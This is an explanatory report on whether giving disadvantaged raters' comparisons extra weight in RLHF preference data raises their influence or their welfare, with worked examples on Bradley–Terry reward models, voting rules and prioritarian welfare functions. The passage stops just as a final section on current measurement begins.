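# Giving Disadvantaged Raters More Weight in AI Preference Data: More Influence or More Welfare?

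## How do raters' comparisons shape a model, and why would some count for more?

Companies train AI chat systems partly on human judgments. A rater (many papers say annotator or labeller) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. They then adjust the chat system to produce high-scoring responses. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most users, who talk to the finished system or live with its effects, are not raters.

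Raters disagree, and disadvantaged groups may have so few raters that everyone else's choices decide the outcome. One proposal is to count disadvantaged raters' comparisons more heavily in training. This is easy to do, but its effect is harder to determine because a group can gain influence over a model without the model doing more for the group's wellbeing.

### One comparison, start to finish

Suppose a user writes that the benefits office has stopped her payments and asks what to do. The system drafts two responses. Response A explains how to appeal and warns that the deadline may be close. Response B offers sympathy and a plan for cutting household spending. A rater who once lost an appeal by filing late picks A.

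Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks what happens next into steps. If several raters judged the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. The developer then trains the reward model on the verdicts and uses it to guide the fine-tuning of the AI system. The data records only three things about our rater's choice: the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. It doesn't record why she chose A or how strongly she felt about it.

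To learn from such records, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a rater will pick each 50% of the time. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, it predicts a rater will pick A about 62% of the time. A gap of three points would raise that to about 95%.

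Training consists of making the raters' actual choices look as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as a sum over all comparisons:

Loss = Σ log( 1 + exp( −[ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] ) )

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a pick of A adds 0.47 to the loss and a pick of B would add 0.97, so choices the model considered less likely add more. After each comparison, the training algorithm raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. The push equals one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.38 for the pick of A and would have been 0.62 for a pick of B.

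The last stage trains the AI system itself to achieve a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. A setting, β, controls how much drift the developer tolerates. In the idealised solution, the system produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr). Suppose the original system gave A and B equally often. With β at 1, our half-point gap makes A about 1.6 times as likely as B; with β at 10, it makes A about 150 times as likely. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the trained system. Any small change in scores from counting some raters more can grow in the same way.

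Some developers train without a separate reward model. They often use Direct Preference Optimization, which applies a loss of the same logistic form directly to the AI system's response probabilities. Everything below about weights also applies to this method.

### Two ways to count a group more

The first way is to put a multiplier on each term of the loss, according to the group g of the rater who supplied it:

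Weighted loss = Σ w(g) × log( 1 + exp( −[ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] ) )

If the benefits claimant's group has a weight of 3, her pick of A pushes the scores by 1.13 instead of 0.38, as if the dataset held three copies of that comparison. The multiplier w is a **voice weight**, which sets how much a rater's comparisons count in training.

The second way leaves the loss unchanged and samples the group's comparisons more often. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, prove that the two ways give the same objective on average. They select a panel of k raters by lottery under demographic quotas, as is done for citizens' assemblies, and train only on the panel's comparisons. A rater contributes her average loss divided by k if she is selected and nothing if she is not. Her expected contribution is that amount times her chance of selection, so a developer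 gets the same expected objective by keeping every rater and weighting each by her chance of selection.

Methods that agree on average can still produce different models. Sana and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics alongside their choices. Weighting kept all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, while the single panel they drew had 145 raters and 5,737 comparisons. GPT-5.2 then judged the trained models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 US adults had helped write. For the largest model they trained, GPT-5.2 chose the weighted version over the unweighted one 52% of the time, and the panel version over the unweighted one 62% of the time.

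Demographics may not explain the whole gain in the first of those figures, because the weighted run also divided each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons she had supplied, and the unweighted run did not. Without that division, a rater who submits 200 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who submits 20, so a developer who sums over comparisons gives some raters more weight than others, even without intending to.

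The weights in that experiment are meant for **representation correction**, which brings a group up to its share of a target population. As in polling, a group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. A group that makes up 12% of the population and 4% of the raters gets a weight of 3, and everyone else gets about 0.92. The group then has 12% of the total influence if each rater supplies the same number of comparisons. This method corrects only for the attributes on the developer's list. Sana and colleagues matched US adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and age, but only 56 of the 145 people on their panel were in the United States.

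A **compensatory weight** goes further, raising a disadvantaged group's influence above its population share because the group is disadvantaged. Doubling the weight in the example from 3 to 6 would give 12% of the population about 21% of the influence. Representation correction requires a census and a view about whom the model is for, but no theory of disadvantage. This report is about compensatory weights, which need further justification.

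### A multiplier on judgments

The most tempting justification is that the worse off deserve priority. Many people hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has little, and a compensatory weight looks like that idea in code. The central argument against reading it this way starts from a second kind of multiplier. A **welfare weight** sets how much a gain or loss in a person's wellbeing counts in the objective. A developer who used welfare weights would estimate what each response does to the lives of the people it reaches, multiply each person's gain or loss by that person's weight, and add up the results. (Prioritarian objectives get such weights by passing wellbeing through a concave function, so that gains count for more lower down.)

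The weighted loss contains prompts, pairs of responses, a record of which response won, and the group of the rater who chose. It doesn't include anyone's health, income or peace of mind, how much is at stake in the answer, or who will receive it. Disadvantage enters through w as a fact about the rater, and w multiplies the penalty for failing to predict her choice.

Suppose raters make the same choices in two worlds where the facts differ. In one, missing the appeal deadline costs the user her home. In the other, the office restores payments automatically within a day, and the spending plan is the more useful answer. For any given w, the loss is the same function in both worlds, so training produces the same model. An objective with welfare weights would differ between them because the gains and losses differ. A voice weight can therefore change anyone's welfare only through what raters choose.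 Amplifying disadvantaged raters' choices may help disadvantaged users if those choices track what is good for them, but the weight amplifies the choices whether or not they do.

The weight w multiplies a rater's comparisons, not her hidden reward function, so weighting comparisons does not amount to weighting utilities. Reading r as a measure of value to people has some support, since Halpern and colleagues also describe each rater as having a hidden reward function, and economists have long inferred utilities from choices. But a rater who would barely notice the difference between A and B supplies one record, and so does a rater whose rent depends on it. Tripling the weight of both records leaves them equal. The weight also applies to every comparison a rater makes, including those about birthday poems and spreadsheet formulas, where her group's disadvantage may have no bearing.

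Any welfare benefits of compensatory weights depend on facts outside the loss function, but that doesn't mean the weights are a mistake.

### The case for counting some raters more

People who want to upweight a group usually begin with the make-up of rater pools. Sana and colleagues describe these pools as convenience samples, which overrepresent some demographics and underrepresent others. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, developers who ignore differences among raters can bias the estimated reward and build systems that fit their intended population poorly. The skew is not always what one would expect. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's early crowd workers, while Anthropic's were largely white. Selection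 can narrow a pool further. Coyne recounts that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in a 2022 paper, it marked candidates down if their agreement with its own researchers fell below 75%. All this is a good argument for representation correction, but it gives no reason to weight a group beyond its population share.

A second worry applies even when the pool of raters is perfectly representative. One reward model gives each response one score, and a group with a tenth of the raters has roughly a tenth of the influence on it. The Bradley–Terry model treats raters as interchangeable, so it treats a minority's consistent disagreement as noise around the majority's view. (With unlimited data, the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, a classic voting rule.) Many developers also replace split verdicts with the majority's choice before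 training, which removes the disagreement altogether. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer personalised reward models, labels a model trained on mixed data "majority-oriented" and then fine-tunes copies of it on each minority group's comparisons. With separate models, groups don't have to share a single score. A developer who wants one model for everybody has to decide how much influence each group gets, and a compensatory weight is the bluntest way to increase a group's share.

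*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) also adapts a reward model to minority raters, but it sets a weight for each comparison. A minority choice counts for less the more strongly a general-purpose reward model favours the response the minority rejected. The method therefore treats mild disagreements as the more reliable sign of a real cultural difference. Someone who upweights a disadvantaged group across the board assumes instead that its sharpest disagreements are worth counting.

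The remaining reason bears directly on welfare. People who live with a disadvantage may see harms that others miss, as the rater who had once filed late noticed the deadline. Coyne takes the idea from standpoint epistemology, the philosophical view that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation. Often only those affected by a decision can anticipate how it will hurt them. On this view, it matters more that a pool of raters is diverse than that it is proportional. Coyne regards it as self-defeating to recruit a diverse pool and then average away its unusual judgments, and he accepts that some purposes for collecting ratings may call for weighting by group. This is a reason to give benefits claimants extra weight on questions about benefits, but little reason to do so on questions about poetry, and it rests on an empirical claim about who judges well.

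### What developers disclose

The large developers have not disclosed whether they use group weights of any kind. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its account of these workers covers fair pay and workplace standards, but not who they are or how their choices are combined. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, describes reinforcement learning without mentioning raters. In July, OpenAI listed information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data for GPT-5.6, but gave no further detail.

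Regulators and outside monitors have not filled the gap. The European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, on a form with sections for crawled, licensed, user and synthetic data but none for rater demographics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an annual scorecard of AI companies, covers the pay, location, legal protections and instructions of the people who produce training data, but not demographic groups or weights. The average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

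To weight raters by group, a developer must also know which group each rater belongs to, and Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely record this. The problem is worse for users' choices. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices train later reward models.

It is equally unclear how far AI feedback has replaced human raters. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. According to Coyne, early studies found that this matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks and cost much less. In Constitutional AI, the best-known variant, the model applies written principles that people have chosen, and Anthropic says its post-training aims at the values in such a document. Human comparisons have not disappeared. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists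 preference data for reinforcement learning, feedback that users submit through rating buttons, and synthetic data from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, as well as work by vendors and experienced professionals. Neither company gives the split between human and AI feedback.

When a language model makes the comparisons, there is no rater whose group could be given a voice weight. Influence comes instead from the people who write the principles and from the text that taught the judging model how to interpret them. Some designers have let a representative outside body choose the principles, an approach they call Collective Constitutional AI. The choice between proportional and extra influence then applies to seats on that body instead of terms in a loss.

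## What changes in the learned reward when a group's comparisons count for more?

Simple algebra shows that, where people still supply the comparisons, a larger voice weight moves the reward model's scores away from those that everyone else's choices would produce and towards those that the upweighted group's choices alone would produce. In the simplest case, no weight can move the scores beyond those the group's choices alone would produce.

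### One pair of responses

In the example of the user whose benefits have stopped, many raters compare the response about appealing (y) with the response about cutting spending (y′). Group D, the disadvantaged group, supplies 20% of the comparisons and prefers y 90% of the time. Group A, everyone else, supplies 80% and prefers y 40% of the time. The developer gives each of group D's comparisons a weight of w and leaves group A's at 1.

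Let Δ stand for the score gap r(y) − r(y′), and q for the weighted share of comparisons that favour y. The average loss is then

Loss(Δ) = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log( 1 − σ(Δ) )

The slope of this function is σ(Δ) − q. Training lowers the loss until the slope reaches zero, which happens when the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals q. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the weighted share:

Δ = log( q / (1 − q) ), with q = (0.8 × 0.4 + w × 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 + w × 0.2)

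| Weight on group D | Group D's share of the influence | Weighted share preferring y | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.614 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.757 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| Without limit | 100% | 0.900 | 2.20 |

Without extra weight, the two groups' preferences cancel out and the reward model scores the two responses the same. As w grows, q moves from 0.5 towards group D's 0.9 but never past it, so the gap between the scores cannot exceed the log-odds of 0.9, about 2.20. The limit is 2.20 because group D chose the spending plan a tenth of the time. If the group had split 55 to 45, no weight could have raised the gap above 0.20, even if the appeal decided whether people kept their homes. If both groups had preferred y equally often, the weight would have changed nothing, since q would be the same for every w.

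If the original system gave y and y′ equally often and the drift setting β is 1, the trained system gives y exactly as often as the weighted raters chose it. At a weight of 3, that is 61% of the time. If β is 10, the same reward gap of 0.47 makes the system give y 99% of the time.

### Many responses

With more than two responses, the reward model has to combine many pairwise shares into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

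Their proof is short. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score it needs. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average, over alternatives z, of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y, z). At the minimum this slope is zero, and the average of P(y, z) is by definition the Borda score, so

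Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. The fitted scores therefore rank responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

The proof holds however the developer arrived at P(y, z). With voice weights, P(y, z) becomes the weighted share of raters who prefer y to z, and the reward model ranks responses by a **weighted Borda score**. If both groups compare the same mix of responses, this score is a weighted average of the two groups' own Borda scores. In our example, group D's score counts for 43% of that average at a weight of 3. If group D's raters saw a different mix, the weight also makes the pairs they compared count for more, which alone can change the ranking.

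*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, also orders responses by Borda score. It also shows that this order can depend heavily on the mix of alternatives the developer sampled. In one example, two equally large groups of raters disagree about which of two responses is best, and a third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. Raising that share to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Whether a given voice weight is enough to put group D's favourite first can also depend on which alternatives were sampled and how often.

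### If developers take a vote first

Giving a group's comparisons more weight has a different effect when developers replace split verdicts with the majority's choice before training. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on majority labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins.

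*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difference. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last. If we pool all their comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so red comes top although three of the five people prefer blue. If we first take a majority vote on each pair, blue beats red and green by three to two each and comes top.

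Now suppose that the two people who like red are group D, and that each of their votes has a weight of w. Red then gets 2w votes against blue's 3. Any weight below 1.5 leaves the ranking unchanged, with blue on top. Any weight above 1.5 produces the ranking red, green, blue, which is group D's own ranking. A developer who tries weights of 1.2 and 1.4 would see no effect, but at 1.6 the other three people would lose every contest on which the groups disagree.

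Majority labels also remove the ceiling on the score gap shown in the earlier table. At any weight above 1, more than half of the weighted comparisons favour the advice about appealing, so the majority label is y. Training then proceeds as if every rater had chosen y, and the gap keeps widening until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores limits it. The developer must also apply the weight before the vote, because the merged label isn't tied to any one group.

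How often this matters is unclear. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use majority labels. Xiao and colleagues argue that most comparisons have only one rater, and so no majority vote, because a second rater would double the cost. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) supports them for at least one system, OpenAI's InstructGPT. It reports that most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

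### One rater to a pair

If only one rater has compared y with y′, and the reward model can give each response any score, the weight on her comparison has no effect. Her term in the loss is w × log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which shrinks towards zero as the gap Δ grows, whether w is 1 or 3.

Weights still matter in practice because a reward model scores every response with the same parameters. If a rater in group D favours advice about appealing in one conversation and a rater in group A rejects it in a similar one, training has to compromise between them, and the weights shift the compromise towards the rater who counts for more. But a large enough network can avoid the compromise by learning each comparison separately. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when a deep network can fit all its training data, weights affect it early in training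 but the effect then fades.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that made up for the imbalance, it learned all four at a similar pace, with balanced progress by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of this training, the network reaches the same final result with or without weights, and the weights change only the order in which it learns.

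Both findings concern classifiers, and raters contradict each other in ways that the labels on images of digits do not. When two raters prefer different responses in the same pair, no reward model can satisfy both, so the weight keeps its effect however long training lasts. But when each pair has only one rater, the weight may lose its effect as it did in the classifiers. A weight of 3 may act like a weight of 3 after one pass through the data and like something much closer to 1 after many. Byrd and Lipton found that a common penalty on large parameters restores some of the effect, but then the strength of the penalty also helps to determine how much the group counts. To judge how much influence a group had, readers therefore need to know the number of passes and the strength of the penalty as well as the weight.

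Because all comparisons share the reward model's parameters, a group's weight can also affect pairs on which all raters agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a fixed set of features can rank a response below one that every rater liked less. Training may rank a unanimous pair wrongly in order to fit other comparisons that affect the loss more, and raising a group's weight changes which comparisons those are.

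### A lottery among raters

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a model produced by pooled training gives every person the same expected welfare as a lottery over raters. For each query, meaning a prompt with two possible responses, the lottery draws one rater at random from those who label that query and gives the response that rater chooses.

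In their setting, a response is a list of features, such as its length or the amount of legal detail, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The proof uses the zero-slope condition again. For each feature, the relevant quantity is the difference between the two responses times the probability of choosing the first, averaged over all queries. Training stops when this average is the same for the model's probabilities as for the raters' choices. Since utility is a weighted sum, a person's expected welfare depends only on these averages, so replacing the model with the lottery would leave it unchanged. The model and the lottery can still differ on any single query.

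A voice weight raises the chance that the lottery draws someone from the upweighted group. In our example, group D's raters decide 20% of queries without extra weight, 43% at a weight of 3 and 71% at a weight of 10. If raters always choose the response that gives them more utility, and each rater's odds of being drawn are the same for every query, the lottery is what economists call a random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome.

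The equivalence holds only if utilities are linear in features the model can represent, the training queries match those users will bring, and the model samples its answers in proportion to its fitted probabilities. The second assumption fails if, say, benefits questions are rare in the training data and common in use. The third fails if a developer pushes the system harder towards high scores. Setting β to 10, for example, turns a 61% chance into near certainty. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such sharpening helps people whose preferences agree with the model's and harms those whose preferences oppose them.

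On these assumptions, there is a welfare case for a voice weight. If everyone in group D has the same utilities and its raters always choose according to them, sampling those raters more often can only help the group. But the case weakens if raters choose a little carelessly. Suppose y is better for both groups, and group A's raters choose it 95% of the time, while group D's, who are paid less and work faster, choose it 60% of the time. A weight of 3 on group D then lowers the weighted share for y from 88% to 80%, so the group has more influence but its members get the better answer less often.

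Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general formula for such effects. When a developer slightly upweights one rater's comparison on one query, the change in welfare is how far the rater's probability of choosing a response departs from the model's, multiplied by how sensitive welfare is to the model's behaviour on that query. Averaged over all the training data, these effects are exactly zero, whether welfare means everyone's or only group D's. Upweighting some comparisons would raise welfare and upweighting others would lower it, so upweighting a whole group helps only if the effects of its own comparisons are positive on balance.

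### What the weight leaves out

The odds of the lottery, like the weighted loss, do not depend on how much a rater has at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices, and 80% of the customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, but the low-income students need to know about it. Training on the pooled choices teaches the assistant to leave the information out, which slightly benefits most users and severely harms a few.

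A voice weight could restore the information. If every rater chooses according to income, the 20% outvote the 80% once their weight exceeds 4. But that threshold is the same whether the grant lets a student go to college or saves her ten dollars.

No other way of pooling the same data would solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data omits facts that shaped the raters' choices, such as their income, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to a wide range of assumptions about how people choose. Knowing each rater's group helps somewhat. If everyone in a group had the same utilities and chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the difference in utility could be calculated from the group's log-odds. But large differences are hard to measure this way because choice frequencies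 barely change as the gap grows. With a utility gap of 5, a rater picks the response with higher utility 99.3% of the time, and doubling the gap raises this only to 99.995%. Halpern and colleagues describe other data that could help, such as two comparisons from each rater or the time a rater takes to decide.

Comparisons reveal even less about how well off a rater is. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to everything in one person's life would leave all her choices the same. Shirali and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the observed choices. This rules out, for example, choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person, since choices do not show who that is. A voice weight may stand in for the missing information if group membership is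 a good guide to hardship, but it still gives a comfortable member of group D three times the influence of a destitute member of group A. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average, and write that weighing people unequally "requires strong justifications and is rare in practice".

The subject of the prompt is the easiest omission to repair. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might give raters from that group more weight. This proposal is narrower than a fixed group weight, and it works equally well with the lottery, whose odds would then vary by query. Someone would have to decide which prompts affect which groups. The InstructGPT raters could not have done so reliably, because they did not see the contexts in which people would read the responses.

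Weights that vary by query could in principle do far more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with the right weights for each person on each query, ordinary pooled training can reproduce any weighted average of people's utilities, including one that puts extra weight on the worse off. In our example, suppose again that each group's log-odds reflect its true difference in utility. To reproduce the unweighted average of everyone's utilities, group D then needs a voice weight of 1.39 on the choice between y and y′, but 0.98 on another pair, which group D prefers 60% of the time and group A 40%. No single weight for the group is right for both pairs, and to find the right weight for each, the developer would first have to know how much each choice matters to each group.

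## How does an objective that gives priority to worse-off users work?

A developer who knew how much each response matters to each person could train a system to improve people's wellbeing directly, with little need for raters' comparisons. To give priority to the worse off, the developer would also need to know how well off each person is. Philosophers and economists have worked out the objective that a developer with this knowledge could use, though mostly for government policy in areas such as tax and health.

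### Why a smaller benefit can matter more

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) starts from a case the philosopher Thomas Nagel described. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, the disabled child can get special treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the healthy child will flourish. Parfit sets the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, chooses the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though that child gains less from the city than the healthy child would from the suburb.

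Parfit's Priority View holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Utilitarians often help the badly off first too, because a given sum of money usually does more for them. Parfit rules out that reason here by assuming that each unit on his scale is an equal benefit, so a rise from 9 to 10 improves a life as much as a rise from 99 to 100. On the Priority View, the rise from 9 to 10 still matters more.

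A user's priority depends on how badly off she is, not on how she compares with others. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A developer who made a chat system's answers worse for better-off users would narrow the gap between users without helping anyone. People who value equality for its own sake must call that an improvement in one respect, but a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

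### The weight is a slope

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, defines the view by a formula. Each person's wellbeing u goes through a function f before anyone adds it up:

Score = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(u_N)

The function must always rise, so that benefits are good, and it must be strictly concave, so that each further unit of wellbeing adds less to the score than the one before. If someone at level u gains a small amount δ, the score rises by about f′(u) × δ, where f′(u) is the slope of f at that level. The slope is therefore her welfare weight. It depends on the choice of f:

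| Function | Slope | Weight at wellbeing 4 | Weight at wellbeing 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √u | 1/(2√u) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| log u | 1/u | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| −1/u | 1/u² | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 16 |

With a square root, a person at 4 gets twice the weight of a person at 16, and with a logarithm she gets four times the weight. If she later rises to 16, the slopes become equal and she loses the extra weight without any change to the formula. The slope changes over a large gain, so the developer has to compare f before and after it. A rise from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the sum of square roots, and so does a rise from 16 to 25. A gain of five for the worse-off person therefore counts as much as a gain of nine for the other.

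Parfit left the degree of priority to judgment, and in Nagel's case that degree determines whether the city or the suburb scores higher. The suburb still scores higher under the square root, by 8.00 to 7.63, and under the logarithm. Of the functions in the table, only −1/u puts the city ahead, and only just (−0.150 against −0.151). Someone who shares Nagel's judgment about the two children therefore needs a function that gives more priority to the worse off than the square root or the logarithm, the usual textbook choices.

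Under this objective, a large enough gain to better-off people can still outweigh a small loss to someone worse off. The encyclopedia contrasts this with a rule that always puts the worst-off person first. That rule would prevent one very badly off man's headaches from getting slightly worse rather than cure thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious illness.

### A fixed group weight does something else

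Suppose a developer is choosing a standard answer about stopped benefits for two users, and each possible answer would help only one of them. Advice about appealing would raise the first user's wellbeing from 4 to 6, while a spending plan would raise the second user's from 16 to 19. The plan produces more total wellbeing, but if the score is the sum of the square roots of the users' wellbeing, the advice adds 0.45 and the plan adds only 0.36. If the first user had started at 16, the same two-point gain would have added only 0.24, and the plan would have scored higher.

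If the developer instead drops f and doubles every gain to the first user's group, the advice about appealing counts for 4 and the plan for 3, whether the first user starts at 4 or at 16. This comparison is too favourable to a voice weight, which doesn't multiply gains at all.

The formula's total also doesn't depend on who is at which level, a property that the encyclopedia calls Anonymity. If one person is at 4 and another at 16, the square roots add up to 6, and they still do if the two people trade places. If the first person instead gets a weight of 2 and f is not applied, the total is 24 before the trade and 36 after it. A fixed group weight therefore gives importance to group membership itself, regardless of how well the members are doing.

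Some welfare economists would allow that. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose training objectives of the form

Welfare = average of w(x) × u(x)

where x describes a person and a planner chooses the weights w. The planner may use them to help people on low incomes or to favour a particular social group. A weight tied to income would fall as a person's income rose, much as a prioritarian weight does. A weight tied to ethnicity or disability would stay where the planner put it, and the planner would need a reason for it other than priority to the worse off.

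If wellbeing estimates were available, the slope f′(u) at each person's wellbeing level u would replace her voice weight in the loss. Each training step would move the model in the direction that raises the score fastest, and each person's contribution to that direction would be f′(u) times the effect of the change on her wellbeing. A person whom the change doesn't affect would contribute nothing, so the developer would need wellbeing estimates only for people whom the responses affect.

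### What the developer would have to know

The formula requires an account of wellbeing, wellbeing levels that can be compared between people, a forecast of how each response or training policy changes those levels, and a choice of f.

An objective that gives priority to worse-off users needs an account of wellbeing to determine who is worse off. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, describe a person's situation by attributes such as income, health, lifespan and happiness. Her wellbeing might then depend on her own preferences among such situations, on a list of goods that are valuable for anyone, or on how satisfied she feels. Who is worse off also depends on the period considered, since a wealthy user in acute distress is badly off now but perhaps not over her life as a whole. Parfit distinguishes wellbeing at a particular time from lifetime wellbeing, and Adler and Holtug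 use the lifetime measure. A developer who sees only a conversation has, at best, evidence about the user's wellbeing at that time.

Raters' comparisons depend only on differences in utility, so they cannot determine utility levels. If the person at 4 in the square-root example were really at 14, her weight relative to the person at 16 would be 1.07 instead of 2, even though her comparisons could be the same.

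Comparisons do not put raters' utilities on a common scale either. Suppose the chance of choosing the better response is σ(gap / s), where the gap is the difference in utility and s is the amount of noise in a person's choices. Someone with a gap of 1 and noise of 1 chooses the better response 73% of the time, and so does someone with a gap of 10 and noise of 10. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1 for everyone, so its unit measures how consistently people choose. It can therefore assign the same gap to a careful rater with little at stake and a hurried rater with a lot at stake. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison also gives raters no way to separate what they want for themselves from what they think is best for the public, so their choices may not reflect their own good.

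Collecting more comparisons from each rater helps with part of the problem. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but any concave f ranks the first response higher. One comparison per person cannot reveal this, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same even split as one with strong and opposite preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal how many people hold each set of preferences. But these utilities still measure how much people like the responses, not how well their lives are going, so f would treat a destitute user and a comfortable one alike if both got a utility of 2 from a response.

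The welfare measure that Wojtowicz and colleagues use has the same limit. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for her than a coin toss between the two options. A person who scores zero may therefore be rich. If a developer applied a concave function to these scores, the extra weight would go to people whom the model serves badly. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from giving priority to disadvantaged people.

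Adler and Decancq describe ways to build a scale on which different people's lives can be compared. The equivalence approach measures a person's situation using other situations that she considers just as good. Suppose a claimant with an income of $20,000 and chronic pain would be equally content with $12,000 and perfect health. Her "equivalent income" is then $12,000, which the planner can compare with other people's. Another approach uses the risks that people would accept between different lives. Like reward models, both approaches start from preferences, but these preferences are about whole situations, which raters don't see when they compare two chat responses.

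The forecast has to include what the user does after the conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In another, people rarely adopted moral advice that the system justified badly. The effect of a response therefore depends on who receives it and how persuasive it is.

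Forecasts are also uncertain, and a prioritarian ranking of known outcomes does not determine how to rank gambles. Suppose one response would leave a user's wellbeing at 9.5 for certain, and another would leave it at 4 or 16 with equal probability. If the developer averages the possible levels and then takes the square root, the gamble scores 3.16 and the certain outcome 3.08. If the developer takes the square roots first and then averages them, the gamble scores only 3, so the certain outcome ranks higher. Errors in estimating wellbeing matter too, especially near the bottom of the scale. With a logarithm instead of a square root, mistaking a person at 4 for a person at 1 quadruples the weight given to a small gain in her wellbeing.

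### What researchers can measure now

Rosenfeld and Xu observe that research on aligning language models aims to improve people's welfare but has not made welfare an explicit part of its design. But researchers have begun to measure things that such an objective could use.

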